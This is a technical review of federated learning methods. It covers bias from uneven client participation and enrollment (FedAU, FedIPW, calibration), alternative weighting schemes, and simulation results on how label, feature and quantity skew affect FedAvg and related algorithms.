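| Cutoff $K$ | Emil's average weight | Standard deviation of one recorded gap | Where the model settles (correct: 0.50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 1.4 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 3.4 | 0.39 |
| 50 | 9.9 | 9.2 | 0.50 |
| none | 10.0 | 9.5 | 0.50 |

A cutoff of 1 turns FedAU back into plain FedAvg. Larger values reduce the bias but make each gap more variable, and the client also records fewer of them, so its weight takes longer to become reliable. Wang and Ji express this trade-off as a bound on the squared relative error of the weights, $(p_n\omega_n-1)^2$. Averaged over all clients and $T$ rounds, its expected value is at most of order

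$$K\,\frac{\log T}{T} + b_K,$$

where $b_K$ is the average of $(1-p_n)^{2K}$ over the clients.

The $K\log T/T$ term comes from variance. It grows in proportion to $K$ but shrinks as training continues. The $b_K$ term comes from bias. It falls exponentially as $K$ rises, but longer training does not reduce it. A long training run can therefore use a large cutoff to reduce bias while keeping the variance term small.

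Wang and Ji prove that FedAU converges to a stationary point of the intended objective when $K$ grows with the logarithm of $T$. Not knowing the participation rates adds an error of order $\log^2 T/T$, which becomes negligible compared with the usual error of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ as $T$ grows.

This choice of $K$ depends on the lowest participation rate, which the method is supposed not to need. For 10,000 rounds, the formula gives a cutoff of 44 if the lowest rate is 10%, and 228 if it is 2%. Wang and Ji used 50 in most of their simulations. With that cutoff, a client with a rate of 2% gets an average weight of about 32 instead of 50, so the method corrects most but not all of its disadvantage.

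Even perfect weights do not make up for lost information. When $\omega_n = 1/p_n$, the main error terms in the bound grow with the square root of

$$Q = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{1}{p_n}.$$

For Dora and Emil, $Q$ is 5.6. If each took part in half of the rounds, $Q$ would be 2, with the same average number of clients per round. To guarantee the same accuracy, the unequal pair needs about 2.8 times as many rounds.

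FedAU needs little memory because each client stores only three numbers: its current count, the number of gaps recorded and their average. Some earlier methods instead keep the latest update from every client, which takes as much memory as one full model per client. A FedAU client can also multiply its update by its weight before sending it, so the method works with secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique that lets the server see only the sum of the updates.

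The proof assumes that a client's participation in one round is independent of its participation in all others. A phone that charges every night breaks this assumption. Wang and Ji call the assumption a purely theoretical limitation, and their simulations included patterns that depend on time. The average gap is still a sensible estimate for such patterns. For example, a client that repeatedly participates for ten rounds and then misses 90 has an average gap of ten. But a correct weight doesn't stop the model from moving towards the other clients' optima during the 90 rounds the client misses.

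*Adaptive Federated Optimization Across Smooth and Nonsmooth Regimes* (Wang, Dadras and Yurtsever, 2026) also assumes that clients participate independently. It takes a method that sets its own step size and extends it to clients with unequal participation. It proves convergence for smooth losses and for convex nonsmooth ones, provided that clients compute exact gradients.

### Clients who never enroll

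FedAU relies on each client's participation record, so it can correct only for differences among clients that sometimes take part. Many devices never take part. Their owners may have refused consent, or the phone may be too old to run the software. Morishita (2026), in *Who Trains Matters*, calls the resulting distortion enrollment bias and distinguishes it from participation bias, which arises among enrolled clients.

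Imagine a thousand phones like Dora's and a thousand like Emil's, all of which will use the finished model. Of Dora's kind 80% enroll, and of Emil's kind 20%. Once enrolled, they take part in 90% and 10% of rounds as before. Dividing the summed updates by a fixed number gives these results:

| Correction | Where the model settles (correct: 0.50) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.03 |
| Participation only | 0.20 |
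| Enrollment and participation | 0.50 |

Correcting for participation makes the enrolled clients count equally, but four fifths of them are of Dora's kind.

Morishita's method, FedIPW, estimates a probability for each stage. The enrollment probability $\pi_i^{\text{enroll}}$ depends on facts that exist before enrollment, such as device type, operating system and region. The participation probability $\pi_{i,r}^{\text{part}}$ applies to enrolled clients in round $r$ and may also depend on battery level, local time or recent connectivity. A standard statistical model such as logistic regression can estimate either one. The probability of receiving an update from client $i$ in round $r$ is their product,

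$$p_{i,r} = \pi_i^{\text{enroll}}\,\pi_{i,r}^{\text{part}},$$

and the server computes the update

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,\text{present}}\frac{\Delta_{i,r}}{\hat p_{i,r}},$$

where $\Delta_{i,r}$ is the client's update, $\hat p_{i,r}$ is the estimated probability and $N$ is the size of the whole target population, including devices that never enroll. In the example, an update from a phone of Emil's kind counts 50 times, because the server receives one from only 2% of such phones in a given round.

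Morishita argues against fitting a single model for the combined probability because it would let later information, such as last week's battery level, explain an earlier decision to enroll. Such a model could fit the observed data and still produce the wrong weights.

If the participation probabilities are correct, the expected update equals the average update of the whole target population under two more assumptions. Positivity requires every relevant kind of client to have some chance of taking part. Ignorability requires that, among clients with the same recorded characteristics, those who take part would on average send the same updates as those who do not. If people who refuse consent write differently from people who agree and have the same phone and region, ignorability fails, and weighting by phone and region will not reveal the failure.

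Positivity, the condition that every client has some chance of taking part, cannot be dropped. If Emil never takes part, the server receives the same updates whether his optimum is 1 or 1,000, although the correct answer is 0.50 in one case and 500 in the other. *Anarchic Federated Learning* (2021), which makes almost no assumptions about when clients take part, proves that for any level of heterogeneity, there are losses and a participation pattern that leave every convergent algorithm with an error. The proof uses an extreme case of this problem, in which only one client ever takes part, so any algorithm can learn only that client's objective.

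Wang and Ji conclude from an earlier lower bound that if each client takes part only once, no algorithm can converge to the intended objective unless the clients share additional information. They suggest that clients with similar devices in similar places could share one set of FedAU counters. This assumes that the clients in a group participate at similar rates.

### The error floor from wrong weights

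FedIPW's weights are estimates, and Morishita also worked out what happens when they are wrong. Let $\rho_{i,r} = p_{i,r}/\hat p_{i,r}$ be the true probability divided by the estimate, and suppose it never differs from 1 by more than $\epsilon_w$. For strongly convex and smooth losses, the expected excess loss after $R$ rounds is at most of order

$$\frac{V}{\mu R} + h_0e^{-cR} + \frac{\epsilon_w^2G^2}{\mu},$$

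up to logarithmic factors. Here $V$ measures noise, $h_0$ is the excess loss at the start, $\mu$ is the lower limit on curvature, $c$ is a positive constant and $G$ measures how strongly the clients' gradients disagree. Longer training removes everything except $\epsilon_w^2G^2/\mu$, the error floor.

Morishita uses two equally curved parabolas to show that this floor is real and not just a weakness of the proof. If Dora's weight is 20% too low and Emil's 20% too high, the model settles at 0.60 instead of 0.50, and the loss is 4% above its minimum. Errors of 40% move the model to 0.70, where the loss is 16% above its minimum. Doubling the weight error quadruples the excess loss, so moderately accurate participation rates can remove most of the bias.

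A method that corrects only for participation has $\rho_{i,r} = \pi_i^{\text{enroll}}$, even if it uses the exact participation rates, so its bias floor comes from differences in enrollment. The bound can overstate this bias, though. If every client had an enrollment probability of 70%, $\epsilon_w$ would be 0.3, but ignoring enrollment would scale all the weights equally and not move the minimum. The theorem also covers only values of $\epsilon_w$ up to one half, and requires smaller ones for some problems. An app that enrolls 5% of its users has an uncorrected $\epsilon_w$ of at least 0.95, so the theorem doesn't bound the bias of its model.

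Morishita tested the method on synthetic data with logistic regression, which is simple enough that the correct answer can be computed accurately. Each client's characteristics affected both its data and its chance of selection. FedAvg converged quickly but to a clearly higher population loss. Correcting for participation alone closed part of the gap, and FedIPW came close to a version given the true probabilities. As enrollment became more uneven, FedIPW stayed close to that version, while FedAvg and the participation-only correction moved further from it. The experiment confirms that the formula works when its assumptions hold, but it can't show how often they hold for real devices.

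A bigger practical obstacle is that FedIPW needs data about individual devices that never enrolled. For cases where only population totals are available, Morishita proposes calibration, which chooses weights $q_i$ for the enrolled clients so that their weighted averages match known population averages. Suppose in the example that all phones of Emil's kind are old and all those of Dora's kind are new. Half of the population has an old phone, compared with 20% of the enrolled clients, so each enrolled old phone should count 2.5 times and each new one 0.625 times. The server still divides by the participation rate in each round.

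Calibration corrects only what the chosen characteristics explain. In Morishita's test, it closed much of the remaining gap, but the characteristics that drove enrollment also explained much of the variation in the clients' objectives. The benefit shrank when Morishita added errors to the population averages, and large errors made the correction unreliable.

### When plain averaging is the right answer

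*Convergence of Agnostic Federated Averaging* (Rahimi and Kalogerias, 2025) seems to contradict all this. In its experiments, a plain average of the participating clients beat a weighted average that used the participation probabilities.

They call the plain method agnostic because the server neither knows nor estimates who is likely to take part. Let $q(A)$ be the probability that exactly the set of clients $A$ turns up. Rahimi and Kalogerias give client $i$ the weight

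$$p_i = \sum_{A\,\ni\, i}\frac{q(A)}{|A|},$$

which is its average share of the mean, and prove that plain averaging minimizes $\sum_i p_i F_i(x)$. For convex losses with bounded gradients, the error falls as $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds. Their proof allows clients to turn up together or avoid each other, which Wang and Ji's does not, but it still assumes that attendance in one round is independent of attendance in others.

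For Dora and Emil, leaving out rounds in which nobody comes, the weights are 0.94 and 0.06. The minimum of this objective is the value of 0.06 at which plain averaging settled in the first example. The theorem therefore agrees with Wang and Ji about what FedAvg does. The disagreement is about whether the result is a mistake:

| Method | Loss if both clients count equally | Loss if clients count by participation |
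|---|---|---|
| Plain average of clients present (0.06) | 0.222 | 0.028 |
| Inverse-probability weighting (0.50) | 0.125 | 0.125 |

Each method wins on the objective that it minimizes.

In their experiments, Rahimi and Kalogerias judged results by the participation-weighted objective. They divided MNIST and a synthetic linear regression problem among 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. Sampling weights fell by a factor of about 20,000 from the first client to the last. Plain averaging reached a lower loss on both tasks, and its advantage tended to grow as participation became more unequal.

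The competing rule was a weak one. It gave clients a weight in proportion to $p_i$, and not to $1/p_i$:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{N}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}p_i\theta_i,$$

where $S$ is the set of clients present and $\theta_i$ is client $i$'s model. Frequent clients already appear more often, so this favours them twice. If the server picked Dora in 90% of rounds and Emil in the rest, her total influence would be 81 times his instead of nine times. The weights in a round also need not add up to one. Dora's model would enter with a weight of 1.8, which inflates every parameter, and Emil's with 0.2. Rahimi and Kalogerias point out that the existing convergence proofs for this rule cover only equal participation, in which case it is the same as plain averaging. They did not test inverse-probability weighting, so their results are not evidence against it.

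They also argue on conceptual grounds that the participation process determines what plain FedAvg minimizes, so it makes no sense to choose other weights and expect plain FedAvg to converge to the corresponding minimum. That is correct, but a designer who wants a different minimum can change the algorithm instead of the target. Wang and Ji take the opposite view and consider it generally unreasonable to minimize an objective whose weights nobody knows.

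The choice of weights should depend on whom the model is meant to serve. Weighting by participation makes sense if the clients that train most often also use the model most, but there is usually little reason to expect this. A phone that trains only while charging on Wi-Fi may belong to someone who types all day, and a hospital with a slow connection may have as many patients as one with a fast connection. Inverse-probability weighting then serves the intended users better, as long as the noise from rare clients remains manageable.

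### Selecting rare clients more often

If more clients are available than the server needs, the server can favour rarely available clients during selection and then weight all selected clients equally in aggregation. *Cumulative Utility Parity for Fair Federated Learning under Intermittent Client Participation* (Behfar and Mortier, 2026) proposes selecting available clients with probability inversely proportional to their estimated availability. This avoids multiplying a single update by ten or more.

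According to the proof, a server that makes $m$ selections per round from $N$ clients selects each client equally often in the long run, $m/N$ times per round. The proof replaces the total selection weight of the available clients, which varies from round to round, with its average. This approximation is reasonable in a large population. Suppose 500 clients are available 90% of the time and 500 are available 10% of the time. In a typical round, about 450 frequent and 50 rare clients are available, and each group receives about half of the selections.

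The result fails in small populations. If the server picks one client per round from Dora and Emil, it picks Dora in 82% of rounds and Emil in 9%, instead of picking each in half. Emil is available in only 10% of rounds, so no selection rule could pick him much more often. Inverse-probability weighting could still correct the bias, but it would need large multipliers.

Behfar and Mortier measure fairness by adding up the loss reductions that a client receives during training and dividing the total by the client's availability. They want this ratio to be similar for all clients, which requires clients that are available more often to benefit more in total. Selecting all clients equally often is a different goal when availability differs. If every selection brought the same benefit, equal selection would give clients like Emil nine times the ratio of clients like Dora, who are available nine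 times as often.

### Treating differences between clients as errors

All these corrections assume that a client with unusual data should keep its share of influence. *Asking the Crowd the Right Question* (Kuruzov, Vishovan and colleagues, 2026) instead treats the clients' data as imperfect measurements of the same truth, as when hospitals measure the same biology with differently calibrated scanners. Client $i$'s loss is $f_i = f_0 + h_i$, where $f_0$ is the true objective and $h_i$ is that client's distortion. The distortions are independent and average to zero over the hypothetical population from which the clients are drawn.

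The server should then give less weight to clients with larger distortions. Kuruzov and colleagues measure a distortion by its bias energy, the expected squared length of the gradient of $h_i$ at the true optimum, and show that the best weights are inversely proportional to it. In one of their examples, 20 clients each have a bias energy of 1 and one badly calibrated client has 100. With equal weights, the combined bias energy is 0.27, the same as for 3.7 good clients alone. The best weights reduce it to 0.05 and give the bad client almost no influence.

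Nobody can observe $f_0$, so the paper's method, CROWD, estimates the bias energies from how the clients' gradients differ. In each round it subtracts the average gradient from each client's gradient, which cancels the part that comes from $f_0$. Repeating this over many rounds averages out the sampling noise, and a further calculation recovers the bias energies. CROWD cannot detect a distortion that all clients share. If every scanner has the same error, the gradients are the same as they would be if the scanners were correct and the truth were different.

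CROWD can also work when only some clients report in each round, but its analysis assumes that the server picks them uniformly at random, independently of their distortions. It therefore does not solve the problem of participation that depends on the data. If badly calibrated hospitals drop out more often, the average of the clients present is no longer a neutral reference point, and this cannot be detected from the updates alone.

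CROWD can even change a client's weight in the opposite direction from FedAU. FedAU would give more weight to a rural clinic with unusual patients and an unreliable connection because the clinic rarely takes part, whereas CROWD would tend to give it less because its gradients differ from everyone else's. Reducing the clinic's weight is right if the difference comes from a faulty scanner, but not if it comes from the patients.

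## What simulations show about the damage from each kind of skew

The calculations show that FedAvg can go wrong when clients differ, but not how much accuracy a neural network loses. To measure the loss, researchers train the same network several times on the same examples, changing only how they divide the examples among clients. In these experiments, uneven classes reduce accuracy by far the most, while uneven amounts of data alone hardly reduce it.

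### Uneven classes

McMahan and colleagues counted the rounds that a small network needed to reach 97% accuracy on handwritten digits. With the data split evenly across clients, it needed 1,468 rounds if clients made one local step per round and 39 if they made 240. When each client held only two of the ten digits, it needed 1,817 and 835. The extra local steps cut the number of rounds 38-fold with the even split but only by about half with the uneven one. Going from 60 to 240 local steps more than halved the rounds with the even split but did not reduce them with the uneven one. On this easy task, the skew slowed training but never kept the network from reaching the target accuracy.

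Label skew reduces accuracy on harder tasks too. In *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data* (2018), Zhao, Li and colleagues gave ten clients equal amounts of data from MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and recordings of ten spoken words. When each client had an even mix of classes, FedAvg matched central training. With two classes per client, it lost about 2 points of accuracy on the digits, 15 on the photographs and 12 on the words. With one class per client, the losses were 7, 38 and 44 points, and smaller batches raised them to 11, 51 and 55.

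Zhao and colleagues also varied the skew more gradually. They measured it by the distance between a client's class shares and those of all the data,

$$\sum_i \bigl|p^{(k)}(i) - p(i)\bigr|,$$

where $p^{(k)}(i)$ is the share of class $i$ on client $k$ and $p(i)$ its share overall. They call this the earth mover's distance. With ten equally common classes, it is 0 for a client with an even mix, 1.6 for one with two equal classes and 1.8 for one with a single class.

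| Distance | Digits | CIFAR-10 | Spoken words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 81% | 85% |
| 0.72 | 99% | 80% | 84% |
| 1.08 | 98% | 78% | 83% |
| 1.44 | 98% | 74% | 80% |
| 1.62 | 98% | 69% | 76% |
| 1.764 | 96% | 54% | 58% |
| 1.8 | 92% | 44% | 45% |

Most of the accuracy loss occurs at the most skewed end of the scale. A client at a distance of 1.764 must have 98.2% of its examples in one class, and a client at 1.62 must have 91%. On CIFAR-10, replacing 9% of a one-class client's images with images of other classes therefore raises accuracy from 44% to 69%.

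This suggests a simple remedy, giving every client a few examples of the classes it lacks. Zhao and colleagues divided 40,000 CIFAR-10 images among ten one-class clients and drew a shared set, evenly mixed across classes, from the remaining 10,000. With 4,000 shared images, accuracy rose from 44% to 74%. Sending each client a random half of the shared set, together with a starting model trained on all of it, worked almost as well.

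The reported amount of shared data, 5% of the total, makes the remedy sound smaller than it is. Each client had only 4,000 images of its own, so the 2,000 it received made up a third of its training set. The starting model, trained only on the shared images, already reached about 60% accuracy, compared with 44% for FedAvg without them. The remedy also requires the server to have suitable labelled data.

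### Label, feature and quantity skew in one benchmark

Papers that introduce a new algorithm usually test it on one or two kinds of split. Li, Diao and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data Silos*, built a benchmark, NIID-Bench, to compare FedAvg, FedProx, SCAFFOLD and FedNova on six:

- two kinds of label skew: a fixed number of classes per client, and a Dirichlet split with parameter 0.5
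- three kinds of feature skew: different amounts of noise added to clients' images, an artificial set of points in a cube, and handwritten digits divided by writer
- quantity skew: a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.5 sets each client's share of the examples, but the mix of classes stays the same.

Six of the nine datasets contain images or points, and the other three are tables of census records, news texts and forest measurements. In the main comparison, ten clients (four for the cube) took part in all 50 rounds and went through their data ten times per round. The table gives FedAvg's average accuracy over three runs on the four image datasets that Li, Diao and colleagues split in several ways. Guessing would score about 10%. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

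| Split | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 99.1% | 89.6% | 70.4% | 88.5% |
| Quantity skew | 99.2% | 89.4% | 72.0% | 88.3% |
| Added noise | 99.1% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 88.1% |
| Dirichlet, 0.5 | 98.9% | 88.1% | 68.2% | 86.1% |
| Three classes per client | 98.0% | 80.7% | 58.3% | 82.0% |
| Two classes per client | 97.0% | 77.3% | 49.8% | 80.2% |
| One class per client | 29.8% | 11.2% | 10.0% | 11.1% |

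In these simulations, a moderate Dirichlet split lowers accuracy by at most 2.4 points, while one class per client ruins the model. The one-class results are much worse than those of Zhao and colleagues, who got 92% on MNIST and 44% on CIFAR-10. Their clients went through the data once per round for 500 rounds, and their networks were also different, so the same split can lower accuracy by different amounts in different experiments.

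Accuracy fell more on the tabular datasets. On the news texts, which have two classes, the Dirichlet split reduced FedAvg's accuracy from 96.8% to 48.2%. Several other runs on this dataset scored 51.8%. The two scores add up to 100%, so each model had probably learned to put every text in a single class.

Quantity skew did not measurably harm FedAvg on most datasets. This agrees with the calculation for unequal local work, in which extra steps bias the average only if the clients' optima differ. Under quantity skew, clients have the same mix of data, so their optima are nearly the same.

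The methods designed to correct for differences between clients did worse. On CIFAR-10 with quantity skew, SCAFFOLD reached 62.4% accuracy and FedNova 10.0%, and on SVHN they reached 11.0% and 41.3%. FedNova may have done badly because its server takes too large a step. It divides each client's update by the client's number of steps, which is proportional to its number of examples. This cancels the weighting by size, so every update gets the same multiplier, $\sum_j p_j^2$, where $p_j$ is client $j$'s share of the data. With ten equal clients, the multiplier is 0.1 and the ten multipliers add up to 1. With the benchmark's quantity skew, the multiplier averages 0.25 and the total is 2.5. That total is correct if small clients have moved much less than large ones, but after ten passes through the data, even a small client may have moved most of the way to its optimum, and the server then overshoots.

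No algorithm was best in every setting. Counting ties, FedProx had the best accuracy in 19 of the 35 skewed settings, FedAvg in 15, SCAFFOLD in 9 and FedNova in 5. FedProx also had an advantage, because Li, Diao and colleagues tried four penalty strengths and reported the best result. Its largest gain over FedAvg was on the news texts with the Dirichlet split, where average accuracy rose from 48% to 70%, though its three runs varied widely. On images, its largest gain came with one class per client, where it raised accuracy on Fashion-MNIST from 11% to 29%, still too low to be useful. SCAFFOLD did best most often under feature skew, usually by less than a point or two.

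Small differences like these mean little when only some clients take part. Morafah, Wang and Lin (2023), in *A Practical Recipe for Federated Learning Under Statistical Heterogeneity Experimental Design*, trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten per round, and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1. The accuracy of FedAvg's global model varied by up to 7% over the last ten rounds, so a researcher could change the result by stopping a few rounds earlier. They recommend averaging over the final rounds. Li, Diao and colleagues saw similar instability when they sampled 10 of 100 clients per round. In those experiments, SCAFFOLD performed badly on every split, probably because most clients' control variates were out of date.

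Skews can also occur together. On CIFAR-10, FedAvg reached 68.2% with the Dirichlet label split, 68.9% with added noise and 66.1% with both. Adding quantity skew to the noise made little difference to FedAvg or FedProx, but SCAFFOLD and FedNova again did poorly.

### Feature skew and batch normalization

NIID-Bench tested only mild feature skew and found almost no damage from it. In the handwriting test, each of the ten clients received the digits written by a tenth of the writers. Differences between individual writers largely averaged out within each client, and FedAvg scored 99.4%, compared with 99.3% for an even split. Phones that each held one person's handwriting would differ much more from one another.

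The cube test was more extreme in one respect, because each client's points came from two opposite corners and no two clients' inputs overlapped. FedAvg still reached 99.8%. Tang and colleagues found that FedAvg failed on physical equations when clients' inputs did not overlap. The results probably differ because of the rule the model has to learn. In the cube, a single plane separates the two classes, and each client sees points on both sides of it. By contrast, a client that learns how heat spreads from one family of starting conditions may learn little about the others.

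Feature skew causes a particular problem in networks that use batch normalization. This common type of layer standardizes the signals inside a network by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. During training, it computes both statistics from the current batch and keeps running estimates of them, which the finished model uses to make predictions.

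Suppose signals from two hospitals' scanners have the same average but standard deviations of 10 and 30. During local training, batch normalization rescales each hospital's signals to a standard deviation of 1. The server then averages the stored variances, 100 and 900, to get 500, which is a standard deviation of about 22. When the hospitals use the shared model, the next layer receives signals with a standard deviation of 0.45 at one hospital and 1.34 at the other, although it was trained on signals with a standard deviation of 1. Li, Diao and colleagues found that ResNet-50, a large image network with batch normalization, trained less stably on CIFAR-10 than VGG-9, although the two usually reached similar final accuracy. They attributed the instability to averaging the batch normalization layers.

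In *FedBN*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021) propose that each client keep its batch-normalization layers to itself while the server averages everything else. FedBN adds no setting to tune and sends slightly less data than FedAvg. The paper's example has two clients that fit the curve $y=\cos(wx)$ to inputs with different spreads. Their loss curves look quite different, so averaging their values of $w$ does not help. Once each client divides its inputs by their standard deviation, the loss curves become similar. The average $w$ then works well with each client's own scale but badly with the average scale.

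Li, Zhang and colleagues report that FedBN beat FedAvg and FedProx on images of digits from several sources and on three real-world datasets. They also prove that, for a very wide two-layer network with one local step per round, FedBN's guaranteed rate of convergence is at least as good as FedAvg's. The theorem is about training loss, which is easier to reduce when each client has its own scale parameters, so it doesn't show that FedBN predicts better on new data.

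FedBN does not produce a single complete model, so a new hospital has to estimate its own normalization before it can use the shared layers. The method also suits feature skew better than label skew. If a client holds only pictures of cats, its averages reflect the cats as much as the camera, and standardizing by them may remove information that the network needs.

### What goes wrong inside the network

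When FedAvg loses 25 points of accuracy, the model may still contain what the clients learned but fail to use it properly. *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2026) finds evidence mostly for this explanation, but also some evidence that averaging destroys that knowledge.

In an image classifier, a series of layers called the backbone turns the image into a list of features, and a final layer called the head turns the features into a score for each class. The researchers trained networks with FedAvg on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, using ten clients and several Dirichlet parameters. They then froze the backbone and trained a new head on the full training set, which is called a linear probe. If the new head is accurate where the old one was not, the features still distinguish the classes. In a separate test, they retrained the existing head on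 only 200 images, 20 per class. The table shows the results for a small network on CIFAR-10.

| Dirichlet parameter | Original head | New head, full training set | Head retrained on 200 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skew | 68.3% | 68.5% | 65.9% |
| 0.5 | 63.8% | 67.5% | 64.0% |
| 0.2 | 55.5% | 66.9% | 60.9% |
| 0.05 | 43.1% | 64.7% | 53.3% |

The original model lost 25 points under severe skew, but the probe lost only 4. The head is plausibly vulnerable to label skew. A client with no cat images has no examples that should get a high cat score, so its training keeps lowering that score, and averaging carries this bias into the global model. Zhao and colleagues had already found that skew changed the parameters most in the first and last layers.

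However, the researchers had set about 99.9% of these networks' weights to zero during local training to make them easier to analyse. When they repeated the tests with ordinary networks, they found the same pattern, but weaker. Skew reduced accuracy from 74.2% to 49.9%, and a new head raised it to 65.8%. By this measure, about two thirds of the damage was in the head and one third in the features. The probe may also overstate the quality of the features, since a linear layer can learn something even from the features of an untrained network.

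For each class, the researchers also searched for a circuit, a small set of channels that could recognize the class without the other channels. Clients with evenly mixed data developed similar circuits, with an average overlap of about 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. At a Dirichlet parameter of 0.05, the overlap was only about 0.45, although each client's own circuits stayed stable from round to round. The global model's circuits overlapped with the clients' by about 0.55, so averaging preserved part of their structure.

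The skewed model never recognized cats or deer, but with only the cat circuit switched on, it labelled every cat correctly, and the same was true of deer. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each test used only images of the class in question, so a circuit that labelled every image a cat would also score 100% on the cat test.

Comparing the models' features gives better evidence for misalignment. When the researchers passed the skewed model's features directly to the head of the model trained without skew, the head scored 12.7%, close to guessing. After they applied a linear transformation to match the two models' features, the same head scored 66.3%. The skewed model's features therefore contained much of the same information, arranged differently.

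If most of the fault is in the head, a server can repair part of the damage after training. Retraining the head on 200 balanced images raised accuracy by about 10 points in both sparse and ordinary networks. This takes far fewer images than the shared set of Zhao and colleagues, and clients don't need to receive them. But the sparse model remained 15 points below the one trained without skew, and in ordinary networks, retraining the head of a model trained without skew reduced its accuracy from 74.2% to 62.7%. A server should therefore test the new head before replacing the old one.

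### Starting from a pretrained model

Most of these experiments start from random parameters, but a developer can often start from an already trained model. Zhao and colleagues tested this in 2018 on CIFAR-10 with one class per client. FedAvg reached 62% accuracy when it started from a centrally trained network and 44% when it started from random parameters. But central training alone gave about 82%, so federated training made the trained model worse, as it did in the two-client calculation.

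A more recent test used milder, natural differences between clients. In *Initialization Is Critical*, Chen, Farhadi and colleagues (2026) predicted the electricity use of London households from smart meter data. They first trained the model on data from five households, then ran federated training with fifteen others, five per round.

| Passes through the other households' data | Transformer, squared error | LSTM, squared error |
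|---|---|---|
| None | 0.136 | 0.090 |
| 1 | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| 5 | 0.093 | 0.084 |
| 20 | 0.107 | 0.087 |

Five passes of pretraining reduced errors by 32% for the Transformer and 6% for the LSTM, two common types of network for sequences. For comparison, central training on all 15 households gave errors of 0.075 for the Transformer and 0.070 for the LSTM. Twenty passes helped less than five, probably because the model had begun to learn the habits of the particular households used for pretraining. Pretraining also kept the local models closer together in most rounds after the first few, which suggests that it reduced client drift.

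Chen and colleagues got even lower errors, 0.085 and 0.076, without any outside data. In each round, they had each household train the model and pass it to the next, then averaged all the resulting models. This makes each round slower because households can't train at the same time.

These results make pretraining look worthwhile, but they don't show how much of the gain comes from reducing the harm of heterogeneity. A better starting point would probably also help clients with identical data, but the experiment didn't test this. It also used a single random seed, and the errors are the lowest each model reached on the test data during training.

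### What artificial splits leave out

Giving each client only one class of data is the most damaging split and probably the least typical. Li, Diao and colleagues defend it with the example of phones that learn to recognize speakers, where each phone holds only its owner's voice. Most clients have more varied data. Wang, Das and colleagues measured drift on datasets divided by real users and found that the average was close to zero.

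Hoang, Hollweg and colleagues (2026) also tested moderate differences between sites' data in *FedAvgIm*. They simulated nine power inverters, devices that connect sources such as solar panels to the grid, with different designs and only 40 to 390 training examples each. FedAvg performed nearly as well as central training and consistently better than models that each site trained alone.

Extreme splits can also remove the benefit of federated training. Morafah and colleagues found that at a Dirichlet parameter of 0.05, clients that trained alone did about as well as those that federated. A client with one or two classes has an easy task if it only needs to recognize its own kind of data. A method that does well only at 0.05 may therefore be unnecessary, because its users could train alone instead. At parameters of 0.8 and above, FedAvg's global model performed almost as well as with an even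 split.

Artificial splits can also understate the damage, because they seldom link a client's data to its availability. In NIID-Bench, either every client took part in every round or the server sampled clients at random, so the results don't measure how much accuracy drops for a class when the phones holding its examples rarely connect.

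## What simulations show about participation weights

Wang and Ji tested FedAU, which weights each client's updates by the average gap between its appearances, in simulations where clients' availability was linked to their data. FedAU's test accuracy was two to six percentage points higher than that of a plain average. Other methods give frequent clients more weight instead, but some of them address a different problem.

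### FedAU with 250 clients

Wang and Ji split four image datasets among 250 clients with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1. They then drew a score for each class, using the same parameter value, and set a client's participation rate by how much of its data came from high-scoring classes. In one draw, one class had a score of 0.78 and five had scores of almost zero. A client with data from only the top class would take part in 78% of rounds, while a client with data from only one of the bottom five would take part in 2%, the minimum Wang and Ji allowed. The average rate was about 10%, or 25 clients per round.

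The simulations tested three patterns of client participation over time. In the first, clients took part independently from round to round. In the second, called Markovian, a client tended to stay present or absent for a while, and an absent client had at most a 5% chance of returning in any round. In the third, each client took part for one unbroken stretch of every 100 rounds, like a phone that charges at night.

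The table shows test accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on CINIC-10, a larger collection of photographs in ten classes. The figures are averages over the last 200 rounds and five random seeds.

| Method | CIFAR-10, independent | CIFAR-10, cyclic | CINIC-10, independent | CINIC-10, cyclic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of participants | 74.1% | 73.3% | 56.6% | 55.0% |
| FedAU, cutoff of 50 | 77.3% | 76.6% | 62.7% | 60.9% |
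| Division by the true rates | 77.0% | 76.1% | 60.5% | 59.8% |
| FedVARP | 77.9% | 75.3% | 62.0% | 58.5% |
| MIFA | 77.5% | 70.6% | 61.5% | 50.2% |

With independent participation, FedAU beat the plain average by 2.4 points on house numbers and 3.3 points on CIFAR-100. FedAU's results under Markovian participation were within half a point of its results under independent participation.

A higher average does not necessarily mean more equal results across clients. On CIFAR-10, FedAU halved the standard deviation of the clients' losses, from 0.031 to 0.016, but barely changed that of their test accuracies, from 11.6 to 11.2 points.

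### Storing each client's last update

MIFA and FedVARP deal with absent clients by remembering them. Howlader, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *FEDADAVR*, describe how both methods work. The server stores the latest update from every client, and MIFA reuses it whenever that client is away, as if everyone took part in every round. FedVARP computes

$$r = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i\in S}(g_i-y_i)+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}y_j,$$

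where $S$ is the set of $M$ clients present, $N$ is the total number of clients, $g_i$ is a new update and $y_i$ the stored one it replaces. The second term is the average of everything in storage, and the first adds what has changed since. MIFA's average is the same expression with $1/N$ in place of $1/M$. With 25 of 250 clients present, FedVARP therefore responds ten times as strongly to new information.

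A model with ten million parameters takes 40 MB at the usual four bytes per parameter, so storing one update per client takes 10 GB for 250 clients and 40 TB for a million phones. One variant of FedVARP saves memory by grouping clients into clusters that share a stored update, at the risk of grouping dissimilar clients. Howlader and colleagues instead store updates at lower precision. Using four bits per number cut memory by 87.5% and kept accuracy about the same, though they compared precisions on only one split of CIFAR-10.

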